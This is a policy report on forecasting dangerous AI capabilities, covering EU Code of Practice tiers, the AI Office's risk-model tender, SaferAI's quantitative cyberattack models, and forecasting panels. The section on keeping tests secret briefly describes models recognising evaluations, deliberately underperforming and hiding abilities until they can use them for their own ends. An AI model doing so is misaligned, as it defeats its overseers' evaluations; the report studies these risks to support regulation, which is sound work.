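| Cyber offence | Tier 3: the model develops working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or carries out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a goal | The model solves, half the time, attack tasks that take a median expert eight hours |
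| Chemical and biological weapons | Tier 2: the model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021 | The model significantly raises non-experts' chances of success with weapons that could kill more than 100 people |
| Loss of control | Tier 2: the model roughly matches an expert on complex, sustained tasks and can reliably evade detection | The model completes, half the time, machine learning projects that take experts at least eight hours, or more than doubles researchers' speed |

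Such differences can move a forecast by a year or more. METR's revised template adds a second cyber tier for attack tasks that take an expert 40 hours, about 2.3 doublings above the eight-hour tier. If METR's tasks followed the trend that AISI measured for cyber tasks, moving from the first tier to the second would take about 19 months at the earlier doubling time of eight months and less than 12 months at the more recent one. Two companies that agree about the pace of progress could therefore give dates a year apart if one set its next tier at eight hours and the other at 40.

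Even if all companies used identical tiers, their forecast dates could not be meaningfully averaged, because each company forecasts the tier above its own best model. If one company is at tier 1 and another is at tier 2, the first estimates when tier 2 will arrive and the second estimates when tier 3 will.

Even if all the companies forecast the same tier, a regulator could not use an average to predict when the first dangerous model will arrive. Suppose three developers put their own chances of reaching a tier within a year at 20%, 30% and 50%. The mean is 33%. The chance that at least one of them reaches it is at least 50%, because one developer alone has that chance. If their progress were independent, it would be 72%, since 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.72. Developers use similar hardware and methods, so the true figure probably lies between 50% and 72%. A regulator that read 33% as the chance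 of such a model appearing would be badly underprepared.

An industry forecast could also make the individual estimates less informative. If ten signatories adopted the industry average, the AI Office would receive the same forecast ten times and learn nothing about each company's plans. The average would leave out companies that have not signed the Code, such as Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

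The AI Office could avoid most of these problems by asking each company for its own estimate before showing it anyone else's. It could then ask every company about the same event, such as a model from any developer first passing a particular cyber test. The Code does not require this, but the AI Office can issue guidance on it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, so a review is due by July 2027.

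### What the Commission can do with an estimate

The AI Office is the only outside party that routinely receives the full estimates. It can easily confirm that a company has given a date and a justification. Judging whether the justification is sound is harder, because it may depend on training plans and internal test results that the Framework doesn't include. The AI Office can ask for more information, but it needs staff who know what to ask for.

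It may also be unclear when a forecast has come true, because the company decides whether its model has reached a tier. OpenAI describes this decision as a "holistic judgment" based on all the available evidence, and it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. This is sensible for safety, but it makes a forecast of when a model will reach a tier partly a forecast of the company's own judgment. A company that had predicted 2028 could make its prediction come true by finding the evidence inconclusive until then.

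A company's track record will include few forecasts for years, because with tiers for four risks it makes only four estimates at a time. Suppose two of the four dangerous capabilities arrived before the company's 10th percentile, much earlier than it expected. If the arrivals were independent, a well-calibrated company would do at least that badly about 5% of the time, so the result would be fairly strong evidence of overconfidence or dishonesty. But a single improvement in training methods could easily bring forward both cyberattacks and loss of control, which would make the evidence much weaker.

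The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models itself and request that a company reduce a risk or restrict a model. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

An estimate would probably be most useful for planning these evaluations. If a company expected a tier 3 cyber model in spring, the AI Office could aim to have a suitable test ready by winter. It could also ask which safeguards the company would have in place by then, since the Framework has to describe the safeguards for each tier. An estimate would be a weak basis for restricting a model, because the model does not exist yet. The Commission does not appear to have based any public decision on such an estimate.

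A company has little reason to fear a penalty for an inaccurate estimate. The Code states that the information companies submit about future developments "will be understood as subject to change", and the Commission focuses its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the Code. A missing or unexplained estimate would break a commitment, but an honest mistake would not. The AI Office would struggle to prove that a mistake was dishonest, so a company that wanted to avoid questions about its safeguards could give a late date with little risk of a penalty. It would have more to lose if its model reached the tier before that date, because the AI Office could ask why the safeguards were not ready.

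Companies can withdraw from the Code at any time. They would then have to show that they comply with the Act in some other way, and the Commission warns that they may face more requests for information and for access to their models. The AI Office can still challenge companies that stay in, because the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes the benefit of staying in more strongly, as a "presumption of conformity".

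The AI Office may not have enough staff for this work. When the Commission published the Code in July 2025, the experts who had led the drafting of the safety chapter warned that the Office's staff were excellent but few, and constantly busy with urgent deadlines. They said nobody had the job of following the frontier of AI development and working out what it meant for the Office. They recommended creating a foresight unit of people with a strong technical record and expanding the AI safety unit to 100 staff.

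### The AI Office's own risk models

The AI Office has hired some of this expertise through a tender worth €9.08 million. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice divides the work into six lots. Five cover risks: CBRN weapons, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and "sociotechnical" risks. The sixth covers software, cloud computing and methods for testing AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps.

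For the five risk lots, contractors organise workshops with the AI Office to produce a risk model, scenarios of how harm could happen, and thresholds. These guide the choice of tests. Contractors develop new tests for the Commission's private use and fit existing public ones into the same framework. They also write a standard procedure and reporting template for risk assessments, and regularly brief the AI Office on new models, incidents and safeguards. The AI Office can order more complex work as needed, such as studies that measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. The amount of each kind of work varies by lot.

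A simplified example shows how a workshop could get from a risk model to a test. Suppose an attack has three steps, and an untrained person has a 10% chance of completing each one. The chance of completing all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. The workshop decides that anything above 0.3% is unacceptable. If AI helps only with the first step, the threshold is a 30% chance of completing that step, because 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.3%. The contractors then need a test that measures how often untrained people complete the first step with the model's help. A general test of scientific knowledge would not measure this, however difficult it was.

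The threshold is reliable only if the other numbers are accurate. If the chance of completing each of the other steps were 20% instead of 10%, the overall chance would be 0.4% even without AI, which is already unacceptable. The workshops therefore need people who understand weapons as well as people who understand AI models.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, leads the three-year CBRN lot, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). Its partners are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which builds quantitative risk models. The subcontractors are GovAI for threat modelling, Nemesys Insights for expertise on CBRN weapons, and Equistamp for building the tests. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on the manipulation lot, where it will try to get around models' safeguards.

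SecureBio will adapt existing tests for the Commission, including its own Virology Capabilities Test, and develop new ones for threats that current tests miss (SecureBio, 2026). It will also measure how human experts perform. Without this comparison, a score of 60% could mean that a model is far behind a trained virologist or well ahead of one.

Neither the tender notice nor FAR.AI's announcement mentions developers taking part in the workshops. Excluding developers would prevent them from pushing for thresholds that their next models would comfortably stay under. But the participants would lack some of what developers know, such as how often users try to misuse a model and how often the safeguards stop them. The AI Office could request some of this information, but its contractors might not be allowed to see it.

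The results may not become public. The notice reserves the new tests for the Commission and does not commit it to publishing the risk models, scenarios or thresholds. FAR.AI likewise describes them as work for the AI Office. The regulator and the evaluators are therefore building these risk models together, but the regulator will control them.

### Keeping the tests secret

The strongest reason to keep a regulator's tests secret is that developers could otherwise prepare for them. A company wants a high score on most AI tests, but it may prefer a low one on a test of dangerous capabilities, because a high score can mean costly safeguards or a delayed release. If it knew the questions, it could train the model to refuse or fail them without removing the underlying ability. This could also happen by accident if the questions spread online and ended up in training data with standard refusals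 attached.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI's lowest tier for loss of control already includes a model that can recognise, if prompted, that it is being evaluated, and that may subtly underperform when told to. METR's template includes a scenario in which a model hides its abilities during testing until it can use them for its own ends. An unfamiliar test is probably harder to recognise, although a model might still notice that a task looks artificial. The questions and answers in tests for CBRN risks could also help an attacker.

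Outsiders cannot find mistakes in a secret test. If a mistake like the misconfigured router in Zero Energy led the Commission to restrict a model, the developer would have good reason to demand to see the test. Developers also tend to know how to get the best performance out of their own models, so a regulator may underestimate what a model can do without their help. OpenAI treats a single attempt to measure a model's capabilities as a lower bound for a similar reason. The Code encourages developers to share evaluation methods and infrastructure, which is harder to do with a regulator whose tests are private.

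The test questions are also hard to keep secret. If the AI Office runs a test on a developer's servers, the developer may be able to record the questions. The Code forbids signatories from training on material from independent external evaluators without the evaluators' consent, but a company could learn a lot just by reading it. The AI Office could run the model on hardware that the developer cannot monitor, or replace the questions after each use. Both would be expensive, and replacing the questions would make new models harder to compare with old ones.

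Using public and private tests together would solve part of the problem. Developers can already run the Virology Capabilities Test themselves, and METR's template suggests it. If a model scored 30% on a public test and 60% on a private one that human experts found equally difficult, the AI Office would have reason to suspect that the developer had trained the model to do badly on the public questions. It could then investigate without revealing the private ones.

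The case for secrecy is much weaker for thresholds than for test questions. Developers could know which capabilities the AI Office considers unacceptable without seeing how it tests for them. If the thresholds stay secret, companies cannot estimate when their models will cross them. Publishing them would give developers a common set of events to forecast, in place of tiers that each company defines for itself. Some details of the CBRN scenarios would still have to stay secret, and confidentiality law may limit what the AI Office can release.

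## SaferAI's quantitative models of AI-enabled cyberattacks

SaferAI, which is helping the AI Office model CBRN risks, published a general method for building risk models in 2025 and applied it to cyberattacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) is meant to support claims such as "if a model scores above this level on a test, we are 90% confident that the expected yearly damage will exceed $1 billion". A regulator could check that claim against later events much more easily than a prediction that risk will rise "significantly". If a risk model predicted a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses barely moved, its makers would have to find out why.

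The cyber models estimate damage from AI systems' test scores, but not when that damage might occur. To estimate the timing, a regulator would have to combine them with a forecast of when AI will reach those scores, such as the estimates that developers send to the AI Office.

### From a scenario to a test score

The first of the method's six steps is to choose scenarios, because nobody can model every kind of cyberattack. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) describe each attack by who carries it out, whom it targets and how. With four cybersecurity experts, they reduced the possible combinations to nine. The attacker labels OC1 to OC5 come from a scale of operational capacity by the research organisation RAND.

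| Scenario | Attacker | Target and method |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 phishing | An amateur with up to $1,000 | Diverts invoice payments from small and medium-sized firms |
| OC2 data breach | One to three people with about $10,000 | Buys passwords, steals data and demands money from small organisations |
| OC2 access broker | One to three people with about $10,000 | Steals passwords from small and medium-sized firms and sells them |
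| OC3 denial of service | About ten professionals with up to $1 million | Floods the systems of banks, shops or telecoms companies |
| OC3 ransomware, small firm | About ten professionals with about $1 million | Steals and encrypts the data of a firm with 75 to 250 employees |
| OC3 ransomware, large firm | About ten professionals with about $1 million | Does the same to a firm with hundreds or thousands of employees |
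| OC4 sabotage, small utility | A leading cyber-capable institution | Cuts power from a regional electricity company |
| OC4 sabotage, large utility | A leading cyber-capable institution | Cuts power from an electricity company serving several US states |
| OC5 espionage | The top cyber unit of a leading state | Steals designs from an aerospace and weapons company |

The modellers favoured attacks that have often happened and removed unrealistic combinations and near-duplicates. They also kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to help attackers appreciably. So if AI raises the risk in most of the nine scenarios, that is only weak evidence that it does so for cyberattacks in general.

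The second step breaks each scenario into four factors:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

SaferAI breaks attacks into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 tactics, including initial access (getting into a network), privilege escalation (gaining an administrator's powers) and lateral movement (spreading to other machines). An attacker has to succeed at every tactic in the scenario, so the modellers calculate the overall probability of success by multiplying the chances of success at each one, given success at the one before. Small improvements at each tactic therefore compound. If an attack involves five tactics with a 63% chance each, it succeeds about 10% of the time, and if AI raises each chance to 71%, it succeeds about 18% of the time.

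SaferAI's models treat each tactic as either a complete success or a complete failure. Experts estimate one probability per tactic, even when an attacker uses the tactic several times. A more detailed model could map every route through a particular network, but it would need far more estimates and would describe only that network.

In the third step, the modellers estimated the four factors for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI. They used figures from security companies, police, government agencies and the trade press, mostly from the previous two or three years. An expert reviewed each baseline, and SaferAI usually accepted the corrections. Murray and colleagues admit that reviewers may have stayed too close to the numbers they were shown. The data are also thin. Estimating how often attacks succeed requires data on both successes and failures, but criminals rarely publicise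 their failures and victims often keep attacks quiet.

The fourth step is to choose risk indicators that experts can use to estimate how AI changes each factor. SaferAI considered about two dozen cybersecurity tests and kept two. Cybench consists of 40 hacking-competition puzzles, which SaferAI ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that reward people for finding them. It has no reliable measure of difficulty, so SaferAI had a language model rank the tasks in four ways, combined the rankings and asked an expert to check part of the result.

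The rankings let experts imagine an AI that can solve every task up to a given difficulty, but real AI systems can solve hard tasks while failing easier ones. In the best BountyBench result available to SaferAI, an OpenAI agent had found five flaws, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty out of 47. These ranks add up to 113. The ranks of the 14 easiest tasks add up to 105, and adding the 15th would take the sum past 113, so SaferAI treated the agent as able to solve the first 14 tasks, although it had solved only two of them.

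### The IDEA protocol

In the fifth step, experts estimate each factor for AI of different abilities. SaferAI used the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), a variant of the Delphi method in which the experts talk to each other instead of only reading an anonymous summary.

Each expert first works alone and gives four numbers for every quantity: a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. An expert might estimate that attackers with a certain AI would get into 30% of networks, with 80% confidence that the true figure is between 20% and 50%. Letting experts choose their own level of confidence is supposed to reduce systematic errors in their ranges. The experts then meet to discuss their estimates and reasons. Afterwards, each gives a final estimate alone, and the organisers combine these without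 requiring the experts to agree.

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Superforecasters led their online discussion. The experts worked on only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small firms. It had ten quantities to estimate at five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to provide 50 sets of numbers with reasons and then reconsider them. The scenario took eight weeks and cost about $10,000.

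The discussion produced arguments that the numbers alone would not have shown. Some experts expected AI to bring new gangs into the ransomware business. Others replied that the main barrier is trust, pointing out that the ransomware group LockBit had asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. The experts agreed that gangs could automate much of their work, but some doubted that gangs would launch many more attacks, because doing so could attract the police. They also disagreed strongly about ransom payments, because an AI that is good at hacking may not be good at negotiating.

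### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Without AI, 100 gangs each make 10 attempts a year, 10% of the attempts succeed, and each success causes $200,000 of damage. The expected damage is 100 × 10 × 0.10 × $200,000, or $20 million a year. With AI, 120 gangs each make 15 attempts a year and 18% succeed, which raises the expected damage to $64.8 million a year.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Multiplied by | Share of the increase |
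|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 100 | 120 | 1.2 | 15.5% |
| Attempts per gang | 10 | 15 | 1.5 | 34.5% |
| Probability of success | 10% | 18% | 1.8 | 50% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $200,000 | 1 | 0% |
| Expected yearly damage | $20 million | $64.8 million | 3.24 | 100% |

The total increase is $44.8 million, but changing one factor at a time explains only $30 million of it: $4 million from the extra gangs, $10 million from the extra attempts and $16 million from the higher success rate. The rest arises because the factors multiply one another. SaferAI therefore compares their logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. The logarithm of 1.8 is half the logarithm of 3.24, so the success rate accounts for half the increase. With this formula, the result is the same as the Shapley value, a standard way of dividing a joint effect among the factors behind it.

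These shares do not measure how much money a defence would save. If better defences brought the success rate back to 10%, the damage would fall from $64.8 million to $36 million, removing 64% of the increase.

The sixth step combines the experts' estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. In each of thousands of rounds, the computer picks one expert, draws a random value for every factor from that expert's ranges, multiplies the values and records the result. Suppose a cautious expert's estimates imply damage of $25 million (105 gangs, 11 attempts, 11% success) and a pessimist's imply $225 million (150 gangs, 25 attempts, 30% success). The average is $125 million. If the computer picked a new expert for each factor, the average would be only $94 million, because the simulation would no longer reflect that the pessimist's estimates are higher for every factor.

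The width of an expert's range matters as much as the best guess. For quantities without a natural maximum, such as damage, SaferAI uses a distribution whose mean is

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If the damage per attack is most likely $200,000 but could be from $50,000 to $2 million, the mean is $475,000. An estimator who keeps the same best guess but narrows the range to between $100,000 and $400,000 lowers the mean to about $217,000, less than half the original figure.

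### What the study found

Murray and colleagues compared attackers without AI, attackers with the best AI of October 2025, and attackers with a future AI that can solve even the hardest tasks the study used from both tests. They assumed that attackers could use the AI's full abilities. With the 2025 AI, the expected damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios. With the future AI, it rose considerably further.

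Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine scenarios, so comparisons across all nine rely on estimates from language models. SaferAI had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds, and one human expert looked for implausible answers.

Amateur phishing showed the largest increase with the 2025 AI. The estimators' reasons were sensible, since AI can write personalised emails and research their recipients. But neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests phishing, so this result depends little on the test scores SaferAI was supposed to derive it from.

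None of the four factors explained most of the increase across the scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The study found no clear sign that AI would help ransomware gangs move from small firms to large ones. The results for electricity companies were mixed, because AI attracted relatively more attackers to large utilities, but the number of successful attacks grew less there than at small ones.

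In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large firms, the 2025 AI appeared to reduce the damage. The rationale in the language models' output was that unreliable tools would hinder skilled attackers. Part of the reduction is probably an artefact, because the models' ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which lowers the mean as described above.

The human panel estimated a much larger increase for ransomware against small firms than the language models did, in some cases more than ten times larger. The panel's average risk was above the middle half of its distribution because a small share of very bad outcomes raised the average. The experts were also more uncertain when the imagined AI was more capable.

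Some of the nine experts were much better than others at recognising when they might be wrong. An expert whose estimate is far from everyone else's should usually give a wider range. The correlation between an estimate's distance from the others and the width of its range averaged 0.38, and varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across the experts. A high correlation doesn't show that the estimates were accurate, because all nine experts could be wrong. One expert apparently didn't notice the baseline and gave an estimate with AI that was a third of it. Another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability.

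Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions. SaferAI had not yet tested the models against records of real attacks when it published them. The AI that the study treats as current is about a year older than the models that solved Zero Energy.

### Can language models replace the experts?

Language models would make it practical to estimate thousands of values and update them with every new AI release. In SaferAI's ransomware scenario, the models' probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. They also sometimes gave a lower estimate of how much an AI would help attackers when it could solve a harder task, even though the instructions stated that it could solve all the easier ones too.

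*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) tested such panels more thoroughly, though Fritz also co-authored SaferAI's cyber study, so this is not a fully independent check. Lorenz and Fritz first tested the panels on results that could be verified. They hid one AI agent's score on a cybersecurity test and had the panel estimate it from the other agents' scores. Panels based on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 missed by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other scores.

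The panels did well mainly because they recognised the agents' names. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and the tests, the correlation between predicted and actual scores became negative on two of the three tests. Relying on the names was reasonable, since they are evidence of ability, but knowing that one model is generally better than another doesn't help much in estimating how many criminals will use it. The panels' ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases.

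Lorenz and Fritz then repeated three studies that had used human experts. In an earlier SaferAI study on malware, two human panels had differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points, while GPT-5.1's estimates were only 5 points from those of one panel. In the ransomware scenario, the language models' estimates again agreed with the human ones on probabilities but not on quantities. This time, however, Claude Opus 4.1's estimate of the increase at high levels of AI ability was larger than the human experts'. The low estimates in SaferAI's study may therefore be due to the model and instructions it used. In the third study, on melting ice sheets, the language models' estimate of the rise in sea level by 2050 under strong warming was about half the human one.

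Badly worded questions caused some of the disagreement. According to the briefing for the ransomware scenario, 30% of victims pay a ransom, which averages $550,000. Most of the simulated experts multiplied the two numbers and started from $165,000, but the question was about the $550,000. Lorenz and Fritz found the mistake in the models' written reasoning, clarified the question and ran it again. GPT-5.1 then stayed within 6% of the human median. Repeating a question is easy with language models, whereas SaferAI would have had to reconvene nine specialists.

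The simulated experts were also less diverse than they appeared. Before discussion, estimates from different characters played by the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, while estimates from the same character played by different models differed by 4.8. After discussion, the difference between characters shrank to 0.5 points, but the difference between models was still 4.4. Agreement among characters played by one model is therefore poor evidence that they are right. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round answers and the differences between models. SaferAI's nine scenarios used a single model, so the published ranges are probably too narrow.

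### Using the models to set thresholds

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley want to use similar models to decide when the risk from an AI system becomes unacceptable. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) reviewed the cyber thresholds that developers had published. Many relied only on capability tests or narrow scenarios and had weak links to evidence. Meta was an exception because it defined its thresholds by outcomes, such as large-scale fraud.

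Jackson and colleagues propose Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked events with a probability for each link. A change in one probability carries through to the others, so the network can combine different kinds of evidence and be updated as new evidence arrives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model can run a convincing phishing campaign alone. A trial would succeed 80% of the time if the model had this ability and 20% if it didn't. If the trial succeeds, the chance that the model has the ability rises to 50%, and the network's estimate of the harm rises too.

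The Berkeley researchers applied the approach to phishing but did not propose a particular threshold. SaferAI's models are also Bayesian networks, but simplified. They can calculate the overall chance that an attack succeeds, but not how success at one tactic changes the chance of success at another. This makes incident reports that describe only part of an attack less useful for updating the models.

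### Asking about the parts or the total

A critic has argued in a public exchange with SaferAI that breaking the estimates into narrow questions makes them worse. The critic would have an organiser show experts a new AI model, tell them everything it can do, and ask directly how much damage they expect each year. Test scores leave out much of what experts may know about a model. The critic thinks the direct question would do better even if the narrow questions came with a full description of the model.

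SaferAI's modellers replied that narrow questions are easier to answer, as experts in their workshops had told them. The experts also found it easier to agree on such questions. The modellers cited older studies in which people gave better estimates when they considered the parts of a problem separately. They also wanted to know where the risk comes from. A defender could not tell from a direct estimate of $64.8 million whether to worry about more gangs or more successful attacks.

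The critic called easier agreement a bad reason to prefer narrow questions. If experts agree about every part but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the parts fit together. The organiser then settles that disagreement with a formula, without asking the experts, and the result looks more certain than it is. SaferAI's modellers replied that experts who answer a broad question may be imagining different attacks, such as one on a small clinic and another on a large manufacturer. Narrow questions at least ensure that any disagreement is about the same thing.

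The critic also objects that the formula leaves out how attackers and defenders react to each other. More profitable attacks will attract more criminals. If losses grow, companies will spend more on defence, and the easiest victims will already have been attacked. In the worked example, higher profits might attract 200 gangs instead of 120, raising the damage from $64.8 million to $108 million. Better defences might instead hold the success rate at 12%, reducing the damage to $43.2 million. The critic also mentioned government intervention, new kinds of attack, and defenders using AI to find flaws in their own software. Any of these could matter more than a precise estimate for one tactic.

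SaferAI's modellers accepted much of this criticism. They said the biggest drawback was probably that their models are static, and that relying on two tests was another serious limitation. Some experts had said that a test task had little to do with the step they were estimating. The modellers could add links between the factors, but experts would have to estimate the strength of each link, and poor estimates might do more harm than good. The modellers admitted they did not know whether multiplying the parts loses the accuracy gained by asking about them separately. They had no good answer to the suggestion that different interpretations of a broad question might average out.

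The critic conceded less, but agreed that written assumptions make estimates easier to audit and wanted better data on the narrow questions to inform a broader judgment. The critic was also interested in the older studies, though neither side could say whether they apply to cyberattacks. The two sides still disagree about whether experts who weigh complicated reactions in their heads make better estimates than a simple formula that ignores those reactions. The critic's doubts about the formula are justified, but an expert who names a total may have ignored the same reactions without anyone noticing.

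An easy first test would be to ask the nine experts for the total after they have estimated the parts. If their totals differed greatly from the formula's results, the experts would evidently not accept the formula, though this would not show whether their totals or the formula's results were right. Both sides could learn more from a randomised experiment. Organisers would give two groups of experts the same information, ask one about the parts and the other about the total, and compare both forecasts with what happened a year later. They would need many forecasts of reliably recorded outcomes, such as ransomware insurance claims in a particular industry. SaferAI's modellers want to use both methods and correct one with the other, but said they lacked the time and money to do so.

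This experiment could only test forecasts of total damage. The share caused by AI would remain an estimate, because nobody can observe the same world without AI.

### Who took part and who uses the results

SaferAI chose the scenarios, the formula and the tests. Its co-authors on the cyber study came from universities, research institutes and security companies, including RAND, Cisco and the Alan Turing Institute. None of the listed affiliations is a frontier AI developer or a regulator. Outsiders can check much of the work because SaferAI published its method, the experts' arguments and one complete baseline model. It also promised to release all nine models.

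The study does not appear to have used non-public data from developers, which weakened its results. Anthropic had published only Claude Sonnet 4.5's overall score on 37 Cybench tasks, so SaferAI had to infer from it which tasks the model had solved. The public BountyBench results did not include newer models. A developer could have filled both gaps with test results it probably already had.

Information about safeguards would have made a bigger difference, because the models assume that attackers can get around them. In the worked example, if safeguards kept half the attackers from getting any help from AI, the increase in damage would fall from $44.8 million to about $22.4 million. Developers' usage records would help estimate that share, and some developers also have better data on attacks. Murray and colleagues point to a study by Rodriguez and colleagues that used incident records from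 Google's threat intelligence teams, and suggest that future risk models could draw on similar private data.

No developer or public authority is known to have based a decision on the cyber models' results. SaferAI has begun working with AI safety institutes and the European Commission, so its method may have more influence than the results.

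## Expert panels and public dashboards of the Forecasting Research Institute

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to forecast well, usually asks directly how likely a given harm is by a given date, the approach SaferAI's critic preferred. It asks a standing panel of experts, which includes employees of AI developers. Since September 2026 it has also asked the developers' AI models, whose forecasts appear on a public dashboard.

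### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans monthly surveys for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) counts 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys: 119 policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also take part. Twenty of the industry experts work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Most of the policy specialists work for 17 think tanks and research institutes, such as Brookings, RAND and GovAI, none of which is a regulator.

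Employees of the leading AI companies were less willing to join than other experts. They made up 18% of the people invited but only 8% of those who answered the first survey. People with ties to Effective Altruism, a movement whose members often work on catastrophic risks, made up 14% of the invited and 28% of those who answered. The institute corrects for this by giving more weight to the underrepresented groups, which barely changes the main results. But weighting cannot correct for differences within a group, for example if the company employees who know most about the next model are the ones who decline.

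The institute takes its topics from research papers, policy reports, prediction platforms, the writings of AI leaders, an academic advisory board and the panel's own suggestions. Its staff write the questions and the rules for deciding the answers, so panel members have little influence over what LEAP measures. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys, plus prizes for accuracy under proper scoring rules. The prizes are small compared with a developer's stake in regulation, but one skewed answer among hundreds would have little effect on the median.

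For most quantities, each expert gives a central estimate and a range, and the institute publishes the median of the central estimates. The median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of working hours in the United States by 2030. A quarter of the experts put the figure at 9% or less and another quarter at 30% or more. The institute also combines all the experts' ranges into one distribution and calculates how much of its variance comes from the experts' own uncertainty and how much from disagreement between them. If two experts centred their estimates on 10% and 30%, each with a standard deviation of 5 points, the variance would be 25 from their own uncertainty and 100 from their disagreement. Across LEAP's questions, uncertainty and disagreement contribute about equally.

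In the early results, the four groups of experts gave similar forecasts, and the differences were rarely statistically significant. This gives little reason to expect that a regulator could reduce the disagreement by getting the parties to share what they know. Either the industry members had little relevant private knowledge or they did not use it, and LEAP has too few members from the leading companies to show which. However, the median expert expected much slower progress than the heads of those companies did.

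Some outcomes are too vague to score directly, so LEAP asks experts to predict how the panel itself will later judge them. One question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that each one best matched the world. The institute first reported the result as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* argues that the experts had predicted a share of the panel, not a probability. An expert certain that 30% of the panel will choose "rapid" and 70% "moderate" should answer 30% for "rapid", even though she sees no chance of it being the majority view. A comment on *Introducing LEAP* records the correction that the average expert thinks 23% of panel members will choose "rapid". The institute maintained that its main findings were unaffected.

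The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the ninth survey, held in May and June 2026. It reports that the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not count towards the forecast because Anthropic had already released both models. Counting only initial releases makes the forecast easy to score, but a developer worried about government intervention would probably have wanted the suspension to count.

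The survey also produced forecasts that the institute can check within a few years. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. The median expert expects that total to reach $25 billion in 2026 and $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly, or $31 billion and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly.

### What biologists expected, and when it happened

In a separate 2025 study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about epidemics that people cause deliberately or by accident. The experts included faculty members from leading molecular biology laboratories and researchers at biosecurity think tanks, and 27 of them knew both biosecurity and laboratory work. The median expert put the chance of such an epidemic killing more than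 100,000 people in 2028 at 0.3%.

The institute then asked how the estimate would change if AI reached each of thirteen capabilities. One was matching the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which consists of problems about experiments that have gone wrong. The median estimate rose to 1.5% if AI reached that capability. Since each epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people, expected deaths would rise from at least 300 a year to at least 1,500.

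In another scenario, AI enabled half of non-experts to make living influenza virus. The median estimate was 1.25%, compared with a baseline of 0.3%, but it fell to 0.4% if two kinds of measures were in place, removing about 90% of the increase. Developers would have to keep their models closed and make their safeguards hard to get around, and the law would have to require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. Developers control the first and legislators the second, so neither group could achieve the forecast reduction alone.

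Most of the experts thought AI would not match the top virologists until after 2030. In April 2025, within months of the survey, the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model already did. The biologists knew about viruses and laboratories, but the date depended on how fast AI was improving, which developers knew more about. A panel that included people with access to unreleased test results might have given a much earlier date.

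The annual risk is not necessarily 1.5% now. That forecast assumed AI would pass the test by early 2026, which most of the experts considered unlikely. They may have imagined AI improving much faster than expected at everything, including practical help in the laboratory. When a model passes a test early, experts may also conclude that the test was easier than they had thought. Before using the 1.5% figure, a regulator would need to show the panel the models that passed and ask for a new forecast.

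### Four models on one dashboard

The Forecasting Research Institute launched its AIRO dashboard on 11 September 2026. The forecasts come from the four eligible models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one score. No more than one model can come from each family. The institute publishes each model's forecasts and the unweighted median across the four models. In these forecasts, a catastrophe is an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population, which is now more than 800 million people, and an AI-caused catastrophe is one whose proximate cause is AI.

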